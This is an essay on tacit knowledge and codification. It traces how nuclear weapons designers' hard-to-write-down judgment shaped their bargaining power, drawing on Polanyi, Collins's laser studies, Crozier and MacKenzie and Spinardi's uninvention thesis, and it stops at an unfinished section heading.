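# Tacit knowledge, codification and the bargaining power of nuclear weapons scientists and AI researchers

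## What tacit knowledge is and why it can give experts bargaining power

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, formulas or diagrams, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is recorded in words or symbols, so other people can store and copy it without its author. Most skilled work needs both. For example, a restaurant's food will get worse for a while after the head chef quits, even if the recipes are written down.

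That gap gives some employees power, because when the author of the binder leaves, the employer loses whatever the author never wrote down. People who are hard to replace can often get more money from their employers, or a say in how the work is done and even whether it goes ahead. Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability of a person or group to win concessions because their withdrawal would hurt the other side more than it would hurt them.

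The people who designed the first nuclear weapons had know-how that no one else had. Over the following decades, much of it was recorded in documents and computer programs and taught to successors. Scholars disagree about how much was passed on and whether weapons scientists lost influence as a result. Similar questions now apply to the researchers who build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

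### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already given the usual example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat.

Polanyi's explanation was based on attention. A carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail and feels the hammer only as a means of driving it. A carpenter who starts thinking about the grip will probably miss the nail. Polanyi held that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. Likewise, a formula or a map is useful only to someone who understands it, and that understanding isn't on the page. He therefore concluded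 that no knowledge is wholly explicit.

The concept of tacit knowledge began partly as an argument about how much power experts should have. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that Polanyi feared for the freedom of science, which he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia had attacked, and that in 1940 he helped found a society to defend it against state planning in Britain. Tacit knowledge gave him an argument against such planning: if working scientists held knowledge that no ministry could acquire, ministries should let them run their own affairs. This history is a reason to be somewhat wary when experts themselves invoke the concept.

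Polanyi's line also blurs the difference between knowledge that nobody *can* tell and knowledge that nobody *has* told. The British sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career separating the two. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from spelling it out.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls relational tacit knowledge "tacit for no deep reason". For example, an old warehouseman could never write out the location of every part in the store, but he walks straight to the right shelf when someone shows him a broken one. The firm could replace his memory with numbered racks and a good catalogue, which would work differently but well enough. It has not bothered to do so because he is reliable.

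Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, but no one learns to stay upright by reading them.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Collins's example is the rules of language. Speakers know what sounds right to different listeners and keep up as usage changes, without a rule book that covers new cases.

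Whether an employer can stop relying on an expert depends on which kind of tacit knowledge the expert has. With money and patience, the firm can extract any given piece of relational knowledge, though never all of it at once. A machine may be able to take over a somatic skill. Collins saw no foreseeable way to make collective knowledge explicit. He wrote that before AI models could converse fluently, and they make this limit seem less secure, whether or not they have picked up language in his sense. Real jobs mix all three kinds. In his account of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but a person still has to judge whether the loaf is acceptable to people who eat bread.

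Secret knowledge is explicit knowledge that its holders withhold, so it needs separate treatment from tacit knowledge. Collins classes unwritten trade secrets as relational tacit knowledge because outsiders learn them in the same way, by getting close to someone who has them. That is reasonable for a study of how knowledge spreads, but confusing for a study of leverage. A thief can photograph a secret document, and an employer can order staff to hand it over. Neither does much to transfer tacit knowledge, because even a willing expert may need to work alongside the learner for months.

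### The laser builders

The best-known evidence that this matters comes from a small study of lasers. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970 after keeping it classified for two years. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited the study because the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. There was also little room to argue about whether a laser worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

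Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers he traced involved someone moving for a longer period. Even after a visit, first attempts often failed, and the builders went back with more questions.

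A builder working from a laser's circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench. A builder who had seen a working laser put up an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor right next to the electrode. That laser worked because the frame kept the lead between the two parts short enough. At first nobody could say how short the lead had to be. Later, when the physicists understood the electronics, they could specify eight inches or less.

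In another case, the experts did not know which parts of their own expertise mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group could not manage this, but two others succeeded completely, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape from templates and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

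Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own. A skill can therefore disappear if everyone who has it leaves at once.

Collins's study covered only a dozen laboratories, and he said himself that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. Rivalry also makes his findings harder to interpret, because some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which is secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. And outsiders can sometimes reinvent what they cannot copy. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version of the laser.

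The biggest qualification came decades later, when Collins classed much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational, meaning that somebody could write it down. People eventually did write some of it down. The most famous case in the field is therefore good evidence that tacit knowledge can delay the spread of a technology, but poor evidence that it can prevent it permanently.

The delay can be long, though. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Moscow team measured the extremely slow fading of vibrations in sapphire crystals. Western laboratories wanted the material for gravitational-wave detectors, but they failed to match the result until about twenty years after the first measurements. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for two separate weeks, and the measurement succeeded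 there in June 1999. Soon afterwards, a member of the Glasgow team repeated it at Stanford without any Russians present.

Collins uses cases like this to identify four ways an esoteric skill becomes routine. People who work side by side notice things that nobody had thought to mention. Science advances and explains what practitioners were doing without realising it. The skill spreads from person to person while it is still tacit. Or somebody builds it into a machine, which sociologists call black-boxing. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which once depended on the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Any of these routes can make an expert replaceable, and a good apprentice can replace an expert even if nothing is written down.

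### What it costs to write knowledge down

Codification means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, such as manuals, procedures or software. Cowan and Foray's *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (1997) divides it into three parts: building a model of the activity, creating a language to describe it, and writing the messages. In a new field, the first two may well be harder than the third.

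*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) criticizes economists for calling knowledge "tacit" merely because nobody had written it down. It sets aside as uninteresting any knowledge that may be impossible to articulate, and argues that people choose whether to codify the rest by comparing costs and benefits. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* (2013) sets out this argument at length.

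The main cost of codifying knowledge is creating the codebook, an agreed dictionary that lets readers make sense of the documents. The first codebook requires a large fixed investment, which grows when the experts disagree about what they are doing or why. Each further entry is much cheaper, but the codebook needs upkeep because new terms have to fit with the old ones, and in a young field the contents keep changing. The investment yields a high return for a stable physical process and a much lower one for an activity that depends on constantly changing dealings between people.

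On this view, people rarely codify knowledge completely because doing so is rarely worth the expense. Codification can also be incomplete because people cannot record what they do not know they are doing, as with the capacitor leads. They may also record the wrong thing. Kimble mentions early efforts at Xerox that captured how the company thought people ought to work but missed what they did in practice, which turned out to be vital. Even a page that is clear to one specialist can be useless to another. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, likewise says that readers usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to a real case.

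Cowan and colleagues make the more aggressive claim that many supposed cases of tacit knowledge are not tacit. In their account, the group has a codebook that its members know so well they never open it, so a visiting sociologist sees no book and concludes that the knowledge is tacit. If they are right, a newcomer only has to find the book. Kimble doubts that anyone can split knowledge so cleanly into written and unwritten parts, since a skilled performance needs both together.

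The laser study bears on this question but does not settle it. The early articles on the TEA laser were written to claim priority and contained too little detail to build from, so the failure to copy the laser from them proves less than it seems to. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. The more detailed article had reduced the need for contact to a phone call but had not removed it.

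The boundary between tacit and codified knowledge also shifts over time. Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, notes that the technologies used to codify knowledge can improve, so knowledge that was once too expensive to write down may be cheap to record a decade later.

### How irreplaceability becomes leverage

At work, codifying knowledge usually benefits one party and disadvantages another, which the discussion so far has left out. The employer gains from a complete manual, but the expert who writes it becomes easier to replace.

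In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described how maintenance workers in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly protected the power their knowledge gave them. Rules fixed nearly everything in the factories, from job assignments to promotion, but machine breakdowns were the main exception. When a machine stopped, the production workers and their supervisors could do nothing until a maintenance worker came. The maintenance workers explained nothing to the operators, passed their skill to newcomers by word of mouth, and made the drawings and maintenance instructions disappear from the plants. They had no formal authority over production, but everyone on the shop floor had to stay on good terms with them. Crozier concluded more generally that power in an organisation goes to those who control an uncertainty that matters to everyone else.

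In this case, people got rid of explicit knowledge to stay necessary. So how much know-how is tacit depends partly on who gains from leaving it unwritten. Contracts do not easily fix this because, as Ide points out, tacit knowledge is embodied in a person and outsiders cannot verify it. A firm cannot repossess it as a bank repossesses a house, and a court would struggle to tell whether an expert had handed it over.

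A little algebra makes the link from scarcity to power more exact. Suppose an expert threatens to leave. Let *v* be the value of the work per month, *s* the share of it that would continue without the expert, *T* the number of months until a replacement is up to speed, and *c* the cost of finding and training that replacement. The employer's loss is then

D = v(1 − s)T + c

Leaving also costs the expert something, in lost pay or the trouble of moving. Call that E. If the employer makes a concession worth *x* and the expert stays, the employer is better off by D − x than if the expert had gone, and the expert is better off by x + E. Suppose they split the gains from staying together equally. Then D − x = x + E, and so

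x = (D − E)/2

If E is larger than D, the concession is negative. The expert needs the job more than the employer needs the expert, so the expert makes the concession.

The numbers in this table are invented, and so is the unit, which might be millions of dollars.

| Who threatens to leave (invented numbers) | v | s | T | c | D | E | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone pioneer | 10 | 0.2 | 24 | 8 | 200 | 2 | 99 |
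| One of fifty trained designers | 10 | 0.98 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| All fifty designers together | 10 | 0.1 | 60 | 200 | 740 | 100 | 320 |

The pioneer can extract 99, but once fifty people can do the work, any one of them can extract 1.6. The work is still worth as much as before and may be just as hard to put into words.

Documents and training change different terms of the formula. If good records let 60 per cent of the pioneer's work continue instead of 20 per cent, and nothing else changes, the concession falls from 99 to 51. If instead nobody writes anything down, but a half-trained deputy cuts the wait for a replacement from 24 months to 6, the concession falls to 27. With both, it falls to 15. Other numbers could rank the two measures differently, but an employer has more than one way to reduce an expert's bargaining power.

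The bottom row of the table shows the effect of bargaining together. Fifty designers who bargain one at a time win 1.6 each, or 80 in all, but acting together they win 320. Individual replaceability (how easily a programme could go on without one expert) can be very high while collective replaceability (how easily it could go on without all of them at once) is very low. The laser study suggests why. If one designer leaves, forty-nine people can still teach a successor. If all fifty leave, the employer has the files but nobody who has done the work, like the physicists who failed despite having "all the particulars". The group is also harder to intimidate. A single trained designer has no leverage left once leaving would mean a loss of 5.2, but for the fifty together the loss would have to reach 14.8 each.

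The formula leaves out the difficulty of getting fifty designers to act together when each would like the others to take the risk. It also leaves out bluffing, which there is plenty of room for. Collins observes that tacit knowledge makes it hard to know in advance how much time and effort a copy will take, so neither side really knows T. An expert with a better offer from a rival has a negative E, which raises the concession. The rival's gain may also hurt the employer in ways that D does not include.

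Scientists' influence also depends on things other than bargaining. A famous scientist may sway a legislature through public authority, even after retiring, when they can no longer threaten to stop work. A state can coerce scientists by forbidding them to leave or by revoking the security clearance they need to work. Conscience can also prevent a bargain, because someone who resigns over a moral objection may want nothing the employer could offer, and someone who believes deeply in the work cannot credibly threaten to abandon it. Any of these could reduce scientists' influence, so a decline in their power is not by itself evidence that anyone has codified their knowledge.

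### Weapons designers, simulation codes and tests

In the nuclear case, the experts are mainly weapons designers, the laboratory scientists responsible for the physics of a nuclear weapon and for judging whether it will work. In the United States they worked at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs during the wartime Manhattan Project, and at Livermore, in California, which became a competing design laboratory in 1952. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineered the non-nuclear parts. Machinists and assemblers had their own tacit knowledge, and a weapons programme could not do without them either.

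Designers relied on simulation codes, which are large computer programs that predict how a weapon will behave, and on nuclear tests, in which they exploded a device and measured the results. They used the tests to check whether a design worked and whether the codes could be trusted. Dennis cites an estimate from earlier scholars that between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served to confirm the codes rather than to try out a particular weapon. Designers were often happy with a result within 25 per cent of their prediction. They themselves decided what a discrepancy meant, and they called the ability to do so judgment.

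Very few people had this knowledge. Dennis reports that the laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and that the United States had only about fifty such designers even at the height of the Cold War. The country stopped explosive testing in 1992, and in the 1990s it began stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining confidence in its weapons without such tests. Designers then had to rely on computer codes, laboratory experiments and records of past explosions, and newcomers had to learn the trade without a test of their own.

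## The view that mature weapons programmes made their pioneers replaceable

On one view, the first weapons scientists were always going to lose their power, because a weapons programme depends less on particular people as it matures. According to this argument, the laboratory divides the work into narrow jobs, experienced staff write down what newcomers need to know, and computer programs take over the calculations. The remaining work then becomes routine, so managers can give it to anyone with the right training.

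There is good evidence that the work changed in these ways. But the historians and sociologists who gathered it were mostly writing about routine or the loss of skill, and they did not measure bargaining power. The claim that weapons scientists lost bargaining power as a result is an inference, and some of its steps are weak.

### Dividing the work

In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who would direct Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. These figures appear in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a sociological study that also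 draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories.

Oppenheimer hoped to recruit only physicists he and his colleagues already knew. But practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard, and the laboratory began hiring chemists, metallurgists and engineers. *Oppenheimer* (Thorpe, 2006) describes how the army then sent soldiers with technical training, about 1,400 of whom worked there by July 1945. Managers gave the new recruits narrow tasks. One of the soldiers, Jay Wechsler, repaired electronics for the physicist Otto Frisch, who would not tell him what the equipment was for. Wechsler began to work it out only after he found Frisch's name in *Who's Who in Science*. Anyone who knew electronics could have done his job without learning what the laboratory was making.

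General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, seems to have wanted the people under him to be replaceable. He enforced compartmentalization, under which people learned only what their own task required. He justified it mainly as a security measure, but he also said that it improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled that Groves did not want anyone under him to have enough responsibility to become indispensable. Thorpe also cites the historian Peter Bacon Hales, who thought that compartmentalization turned scientists and engineers into workers with a worker's obligations to management.

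Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) offers a general theory of why managers do this. Braverman argued that managers weaken skilled workers by separating the planning of work from its execution. They study what craftsmen do and have a planning office turn that knowledge into instructions. A machinist who used to decide how to cut a part now follows a card that lists the steps. The employer can then hire someone cheaper to follow the card, which leaves the machinist with less bargaining power. Braverman's theory comes closest of the ideas behind the replaceability view to a claim about bargaining power, but he was writing about factories and offices, and applying it to bomb designers is a stretch.

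This view fits the lower ranks of Los Alamos much better than the top. Groves could not plan the physics himself, so the scientists did. They also set up a regular colloquium where staff discussed work from across the laboratory, and Oppenheimer defended it when Groves complained. The physicist Philip Morrison estimated that strict compartmentalization would have delayed the bomb by another six months. But only people with at least a bachelor's degree could attend the colloquium, which excluded most of the soldiers. So the division between planning and execution was between the senior scientists and the people below them, and the senior scientists had helped create it.

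The two groups also had very different bargaining power. Under the laboratory's founding directive, its scientists were expected to become army officers eventually. Robert Bacher, who headed experimental physics, accepted his post but submitted a resignation letter effective the day this happened. The scientists never became officers, though Thorpe thinks compartmentalization had already given Groves the control he wanted. When Groves warned the physicist Ernest Lawrence that his reputation was at stake, Lawrence replied that his own reputation was already made, but Groves's depended on the project. The soldiers complained that they earned less than civilians for the same work, and felt the army pampered the civilians for fear they would leave.

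The people with the narrowest jobs got the least, which is consistent with the view, but they were also soldiers and could not resign. They would have had little leverage even if their skills had been as rare as Bacher's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of narrow work from the effect of being in the army.

### Writing it down

Los Alamos had written teaching material before it had built anything. In April 1943 the theoretical physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures summarising what physicists already knew about designing an atomic bomb. Edward Condon, the associate director, turned the lectures into notes for later arrivals, known as the *Los Alamos Primer*. New physicists no longer had to piece the theory together from conversations with the few people who had worked on it.

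The lectures are good evidence that explicit knowledge can widen the pool of possible replacements. Serber and the other theorists had spent months on questions that a well-trained newcomer could now work through in days. They gave this advantage away at once, apparently without a struggle, because they wanted the project to succeed. The maintenance workers in the French tobacco factories had no such reason to share what they knew, and they got rid of their drawings.

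The lectures covered only part of the job, however. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller, a fellow theorist, not to join Los Alamos, because he thought the bomb itself would be easy once other sites had produced the nuclear material. That was reasonable in theory, since, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, the basic idea of the bomb was already in place when Serber spoke, and the physicists could estimate its power with some confidence. But the laboratory still had to grow to about seventy times the size that Manley had planned. Most of what its staff knew by 1945 was therefore knowledge that nobody had in April 1943, so the lectures could not have included it.

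Serber's lectures therefore made it easier to replace someone whose special asset was knowing the theory, but not someone who had spent two years finding out why things went wrong. This is a narrower conclusion than the view needs. Nor has anyone measured how much training time the written material saved the newcomers, who could also ask Serber and his colleagues in person.

### Moving the calculations into codes

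During the war, people did much of the calculation by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a group of women, many of them wives of the scientists, who spent weeks working through the arithmetic of a mathematical model on hand-operated calculators. Each woman did one operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and passed on the result, as on an assembly line. IBM punched-card machines arrived in April 1944, though the scientists did not entirely trust their output. Digital computers followed in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

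The replaceability view is correct for these women, whose job title was "computer". The laboratory divided their work into single operations that were simple enough to give to a machine, and within a decade or so machines called computers were doing the work.

The designers' case is harder. By the mid-1990s an American simulation code typically ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, and designers had many such codes to choose from. A program of that size preserves many of its authors' decisions about which equations and approximations to use and how to fit the results of past tests. According to one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees, nobody used a new code until it could reproduce earlier results. A designer who joined in 1990 could therefore run a calculation that depended on choices made by people who had retired in 1970. This black-boxing is probably the best argument for the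 view, because the laboratory keeps the code even after an expert resigns and it can no longer draw on her memory.

Someone can run a code without knowing when to believe its results, and the designers insisted that knowing this took judgment the codes did not contain. A code that long also requires people who understand how it works, so a laboratory may reduce its dependence on one kind of specialist only to become dependent on another.

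The staffing figures do not show whether designers became easier to replace. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy in the late 1980s. A new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needed five years to become useful. That seems long if the codes contained most of the skill by then. But there is no comparable figure for the 1950s, so the training period may have fallen from something longer or risen because the weapons had become more sophisticated.

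### Routine work and the third generation

MacKenzie and Spinardi write that by the 1980s weapons design had come to feel much less like virtuoso innovation. Some people in the laboratories found it bureaucratic, unchallenging and "dull". They knew the work, but it is not clear how many of their colleagues agreed, and some plainly did not. A designer at Livermore told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty was chosen for a nuclear test, and that he had seen men cry over how theirs were received.

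Even if the work was dull, that would not make the workers replaceable. Many people find tax law dull, yet good tax lawyers are expensive. Dull work may even give workers more leverage if it deters able newcomers.

The German sociologist Max Weber gives a better reason to expect routine to weaken individuals. He used "charisma" for authority that rests on a person's apparently extraordinary gifts rather than on an office. He thought charisma flourished in times of distress but was unstable. For it to last, people had to attach it to an institution, as a church does when it passes its founder's authority to his successors. A successor commands because of his post, and his authority is weaker but no longer depends on finding another extraordinary person.

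Oppenheimer seems to have been replaceable at Los Alamos. After the war Norris Bradbury took over as director and some of the leading scientists went back to universities, but the laboratory carried on designing weapons. Colleagues whose testimony Thorpe and Shapin (2000) collected in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* had credited the laboratory's success to him personally, and Enrico Fermi called him "unique" among directors. Thorpe's biography places Oppenheimer's life within a long change that also interested Weber, in which science became a regular career inside large organisations and more closely tied to the state.

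Thorpe and Shapin also give a reason not to overstate this view. They found a great deal of charisma at Los Alamos, although Weber's scheme might suggest that a large technical organisation has little room for it. People there could not agree whether they were living in an army camp, a university department or a factory, and Oppenheimer's personal authority helped to settle how they should behave. Splitting the work among thousands of people had made most of them easier to replace, but it had also created a need for somebody who could hold the project together. Bradbury's succession shows that the laboratory could survive without Oppenheimer in peacetime, but it is much less certain that it could have done so in 1944.

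Gusterson extended this history beyond the Cold War in "Pedagogy of diminishing returns", a chapter in *Pedagogy and the practice of science*, edited by Kaiser (2005). He divided weapons scientists into three generations. The first invented the field during and just after the Second World War. The second refined the weapons during the Cold War and learned by taking part in nuclear tests. The third arrived after testing stopped and must maintain the weapons without nuclear tests.

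Gusterson called the overall pattern "involution". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had popularised the term in 1963 with a study of rice farming on Java, where more and more people worked the same fields with ever greater care but never moved to a different way of farming. Weapons scientists likewise put more and more effort and ingenuity into smaller and smaller improvements on an established design. They could spend a career on such refinements, whereas the founders had gone from an idea to a bomb in a little over two years.

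Gusterson's later Institute for Advanced Study essay, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, adds detail on the second and third generations. During the Cold War, Livermore's main product was tests rather than weapons, and the tests also established designers' standing in the laboratory. Aspiring designers served their apprenticeship by working on tests, which colleagues used to judge both the designer and the device. When testing ended, Livermore developed new ways to train designers and rank expert judgment, using simulations and laboratory experiments. The annual budget for stockpile stewardship began at $4.5 billion and had grown to over $8 billion by about 2015. Spending that much to maintain existing weapons fits the idea of involution fairly well.

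Involution means that each extra unit of effort achieves less, which can happen in a field whose experts are still very hard to replace. A government might lose interest in new weapon designs but still badly want to keep the few people who understand its existing weapons.

### What the view predicts about leverage

To reduce a scientist's bargaining power, these changes must lower the employer's loss when an expert leaves. In the previous section's formula, this loss is D = v(1 − s)T + c. Dividing the work and storing it in codes should raise s, the share of the work that continues. Lectures and manuals should shorten T, the wait for a replacement. Routine should reduce c, the cost of finding and training one. In the invented example, the lone pioneer could win a concession of 99. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.9, T falls from 24 months to 12 and c falls from 8 to 4, the concession drops to 7.

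But that calculation holds v, the monthly value of the work, constant. Suppose the programme becomes five times as valuable to the government as it goes from a risky wartime project to the basis of national defence. The concession is then 31, even though the expert is just as replaceable as before. Involution would reduce the concession by lowering the value of new work. So a scientist can gain leverage while becoming easier to replace, or lose it even if nobody has written down what they know.

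The four steps also concern only whether a laboratory could replace individual designers. They give no reason to think it could do without all of them at once.

If codification reduced leverage, though, leverage should have fallen earliest and furthest where the work was most codified. The women who did the arithmetic should have lost theirs first, and they did lose their jobs to machines. Technicians with narrow, well-specified tasks should have been next. Among the scientists, those who mainly knew the basic theory should have lost influence before those with long experience of tests, and people whose skill was written into a computer code should have lost it before the people who decided whether to trust the code. Each group's influence should also have fallen only after its knowledge was written down or programmed. It would count strongly against the view if the theorists, whose subject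 Serber had summarised in five lectures, kept their influence in Washington for decades.

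## The view that designers' judgment could not be written down, and its critics

The argument that weapons scientists became replaceable assumes that their laboratories could put most of what they knew into documents and codes. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) rejected that assumption in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would disappear, and nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented".

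They were writing about disarmament and did not ask what designers could get from the government in return for their judgment. But if designers had essential knowledge that no laboratory could store, they should have been very hard to replace as a group, however many manuals and codes the laboratory owned. It is less clear that any individual designer was hard to replace.

### What the designers said about their work

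*Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the revised version of the article, presents the evidence from interviews. Between April 1989 and December 1991 the two sociologists talked to designers and computing specialists from Los Alamos and Livermore. Neither had a security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided the details of particular weapons. They started with people well known outside the laboratories and found others through personal contacts, so their sample was weighted towards senior staff. They could not ask everyone the same questions, and for some interviews they had only written notes. They let people check their quotations, and three withdrew permission.

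The physics in the codes was mostly uncontroversial, but the designers had difficulty working out what it implied for a particular weapon. George Miller of Livermore said that designers could not even write down all the relevant equations, "much less solve them", and that modern codes still lacked "major pieces of physics". Art Hudgins, also of Livermore, thought the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes for only 50 per cent.

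Designers therefore used tests to correct the codes. They predicted the energy an explosion would release, measured it, and adjusted the numbers they could not derive from theory. The result almost never matched the prediction exactly, so Delmar Bergen of Los Alamos could call a prediction "pretty good" if the result came within 25 per cent of it.

Even a close match between a code's prediction and a test result did not prove that the code was right. A test mostly gave designers the combined effect of everything that had happened during the explosion, not the contribution of each process. Several models could therefore give the same total, and a model that worked in some circumstances could be completely wrong in others. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and the designers did not know why.

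Designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which designs would work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much it mattered that a weapon had aged or that a factory had made it slightly differently. Much of this judgment was routine. When a part was nicked or scratched during manufacture, the factory sent a report to the laboratory and a designer decided whether the damage mattered, because throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

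Hudgins once tried to set all this down in a classified textbook of weapons design, but he gave up, saying "It's too dynamic." This is probably the most quoted kind of evidence for the view that designers' judgment could not be written down. Because the book was classified, secrecy did not stop him from writing what he knew. His remark sounds more like a complaint that the knowledge was changing too fast to keep up with than a claim that nobody could put it into words. Cowan and colleagues would call that a problem of cost, since a codebook for a changing field needs constant upkeep. A team of ten with a budget might have got further than one busy designer, though it might also have produced a long book that only experienced designers could use.

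The laboratories' figures for training and staff also come from a handful of people. Donald Westervelt of Los Alamos said a new designer needed five years to become useful, and Hudgins added that it might take ten to "really train" one. Two of Westervelt's colleagues gave the figure of fifty good designers, down from eighty at the peak, and Hudgins gave the figure of seventy. MacKenzie and Spinardi took all these figures from notes of the conversations. The similar numbers in Dennis's later account may come from the same interviews, so they add little independent confirmation. The estimates are still plausible, because these people had spent years training and working with designers. But nobody seems to have measured how quickly a trainee's judgment improved, or compared trainees who had good documents with those who did not.

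Designers also shared their judgment. Senior designers passed it on to younger ones by working beside them. Younger designers took their calculations to colleagues who had been through tests, and other designers reviewed every design extensively before it went into production. Several people were therefore likely to have a chance to spot an individual's mistakes. This made the laboratory's judgment better than any one designer's, and meant that the laboratory did not depend on any one designer for it.

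### The test pause of 1958–61

The United States had already stopped testing once, in a voluntary pause that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during the pause the laboratories came to rely on their codes more and to trust them more, especially towards the end, when some senior staff left. Charles McDonald of Livermore remembered that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". His colleague Duane Sewell said that people began "to lose touch with reality".

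The confidence collapsed after testing resumed. Designers had come to doubt how their codes treated one effect of ageing, and a test showed that they had severely underestimated it. Westervelt wrote in 1979 that "a cloud of then unknown proportions immediately fell over many of our weapons".

If these recollections are right, a laboratory can become more confident while losing some of its ability to recognise mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the cause was the loss of the departed staff's judgment. The laboratories lost their tests and some of their senior staff within the same three years, and a test settled the matter. Nobody can say whether the veterans would have caught the error. The interviewees were also recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and when they were interviewed, many of their colleagues opposed another test ban.

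By the 1990s the designers believed they understood the effects that had surprised them. At least some of what they lacked in 1961 was therefore ordinary ignorance that research could fix. They also said that the weapons of that period were "forgiving" compared with later ones, so a longer pause might produce worse surprises.

### Uninventing the bomb

Most writers on nuclear weapons assume that nobody can uninvent them. A group of Harvard scholars compared the discovery to that of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this is true only of explicit knowledge. Once enough libraries hold a copy of a document, its contents are safe from almost anything short of social collapse. But a skill decays if nobody practises it and can die out if the people who have it teach nobody else.

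Someone who later wanted the skill back would have to work it out again, because the files never contained it, and that need not be any easier than it was the first time. They might not know whether they had recovered the old skill or invented a different one. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make flint tools have the same problem, since they cannot watch a Palaeolithic toolmaker at work. So if the world stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, which the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi put at perhaps two generations, a government that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the inventing. On the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they also made the argument to newspaper readers, writing in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build one.

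The academic version has many qualifications. A government starting again would know that it was possible to build the weapons, which the wartime scientists did not know for certain. It could recruit people with related skills from the nuclear power industry and from conventional weapons work. It might accept a much cruder weapon than those the interviewees had spent their careers refining, in which case judgment would probably matter less. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore thought that lasting disarmament would also depend on controlling nuclear materials and on governments no longer wanting the weapons. They compared tacit knowledge to friction because it would slow rearmament and give other countries more time to notice.

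Later work has kept the idea but made tacit knowledge a smaller part of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons programme as a large system that would fall apart unless people kept finding money, recruits and political support as well as preserving know-how. Ritchie also accepts that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it was determined to do so whatever the time and cost. In the earlier formula, losing the designers makes *T*, the wait for replacements, very long but not infinite.

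The American experience since 1992 has not really tested the thesis, which applies to a country that stops designing weapons and trains no new designers. The American laboratories stopped testing but kept recruiting and training people, and two generations have not yet passed. Countries that tried to copy other countries' bombs offer a different kind of test, since some of them had detailed documents but little or no contact with the people who wrote them.

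### The designers' interest in being needed

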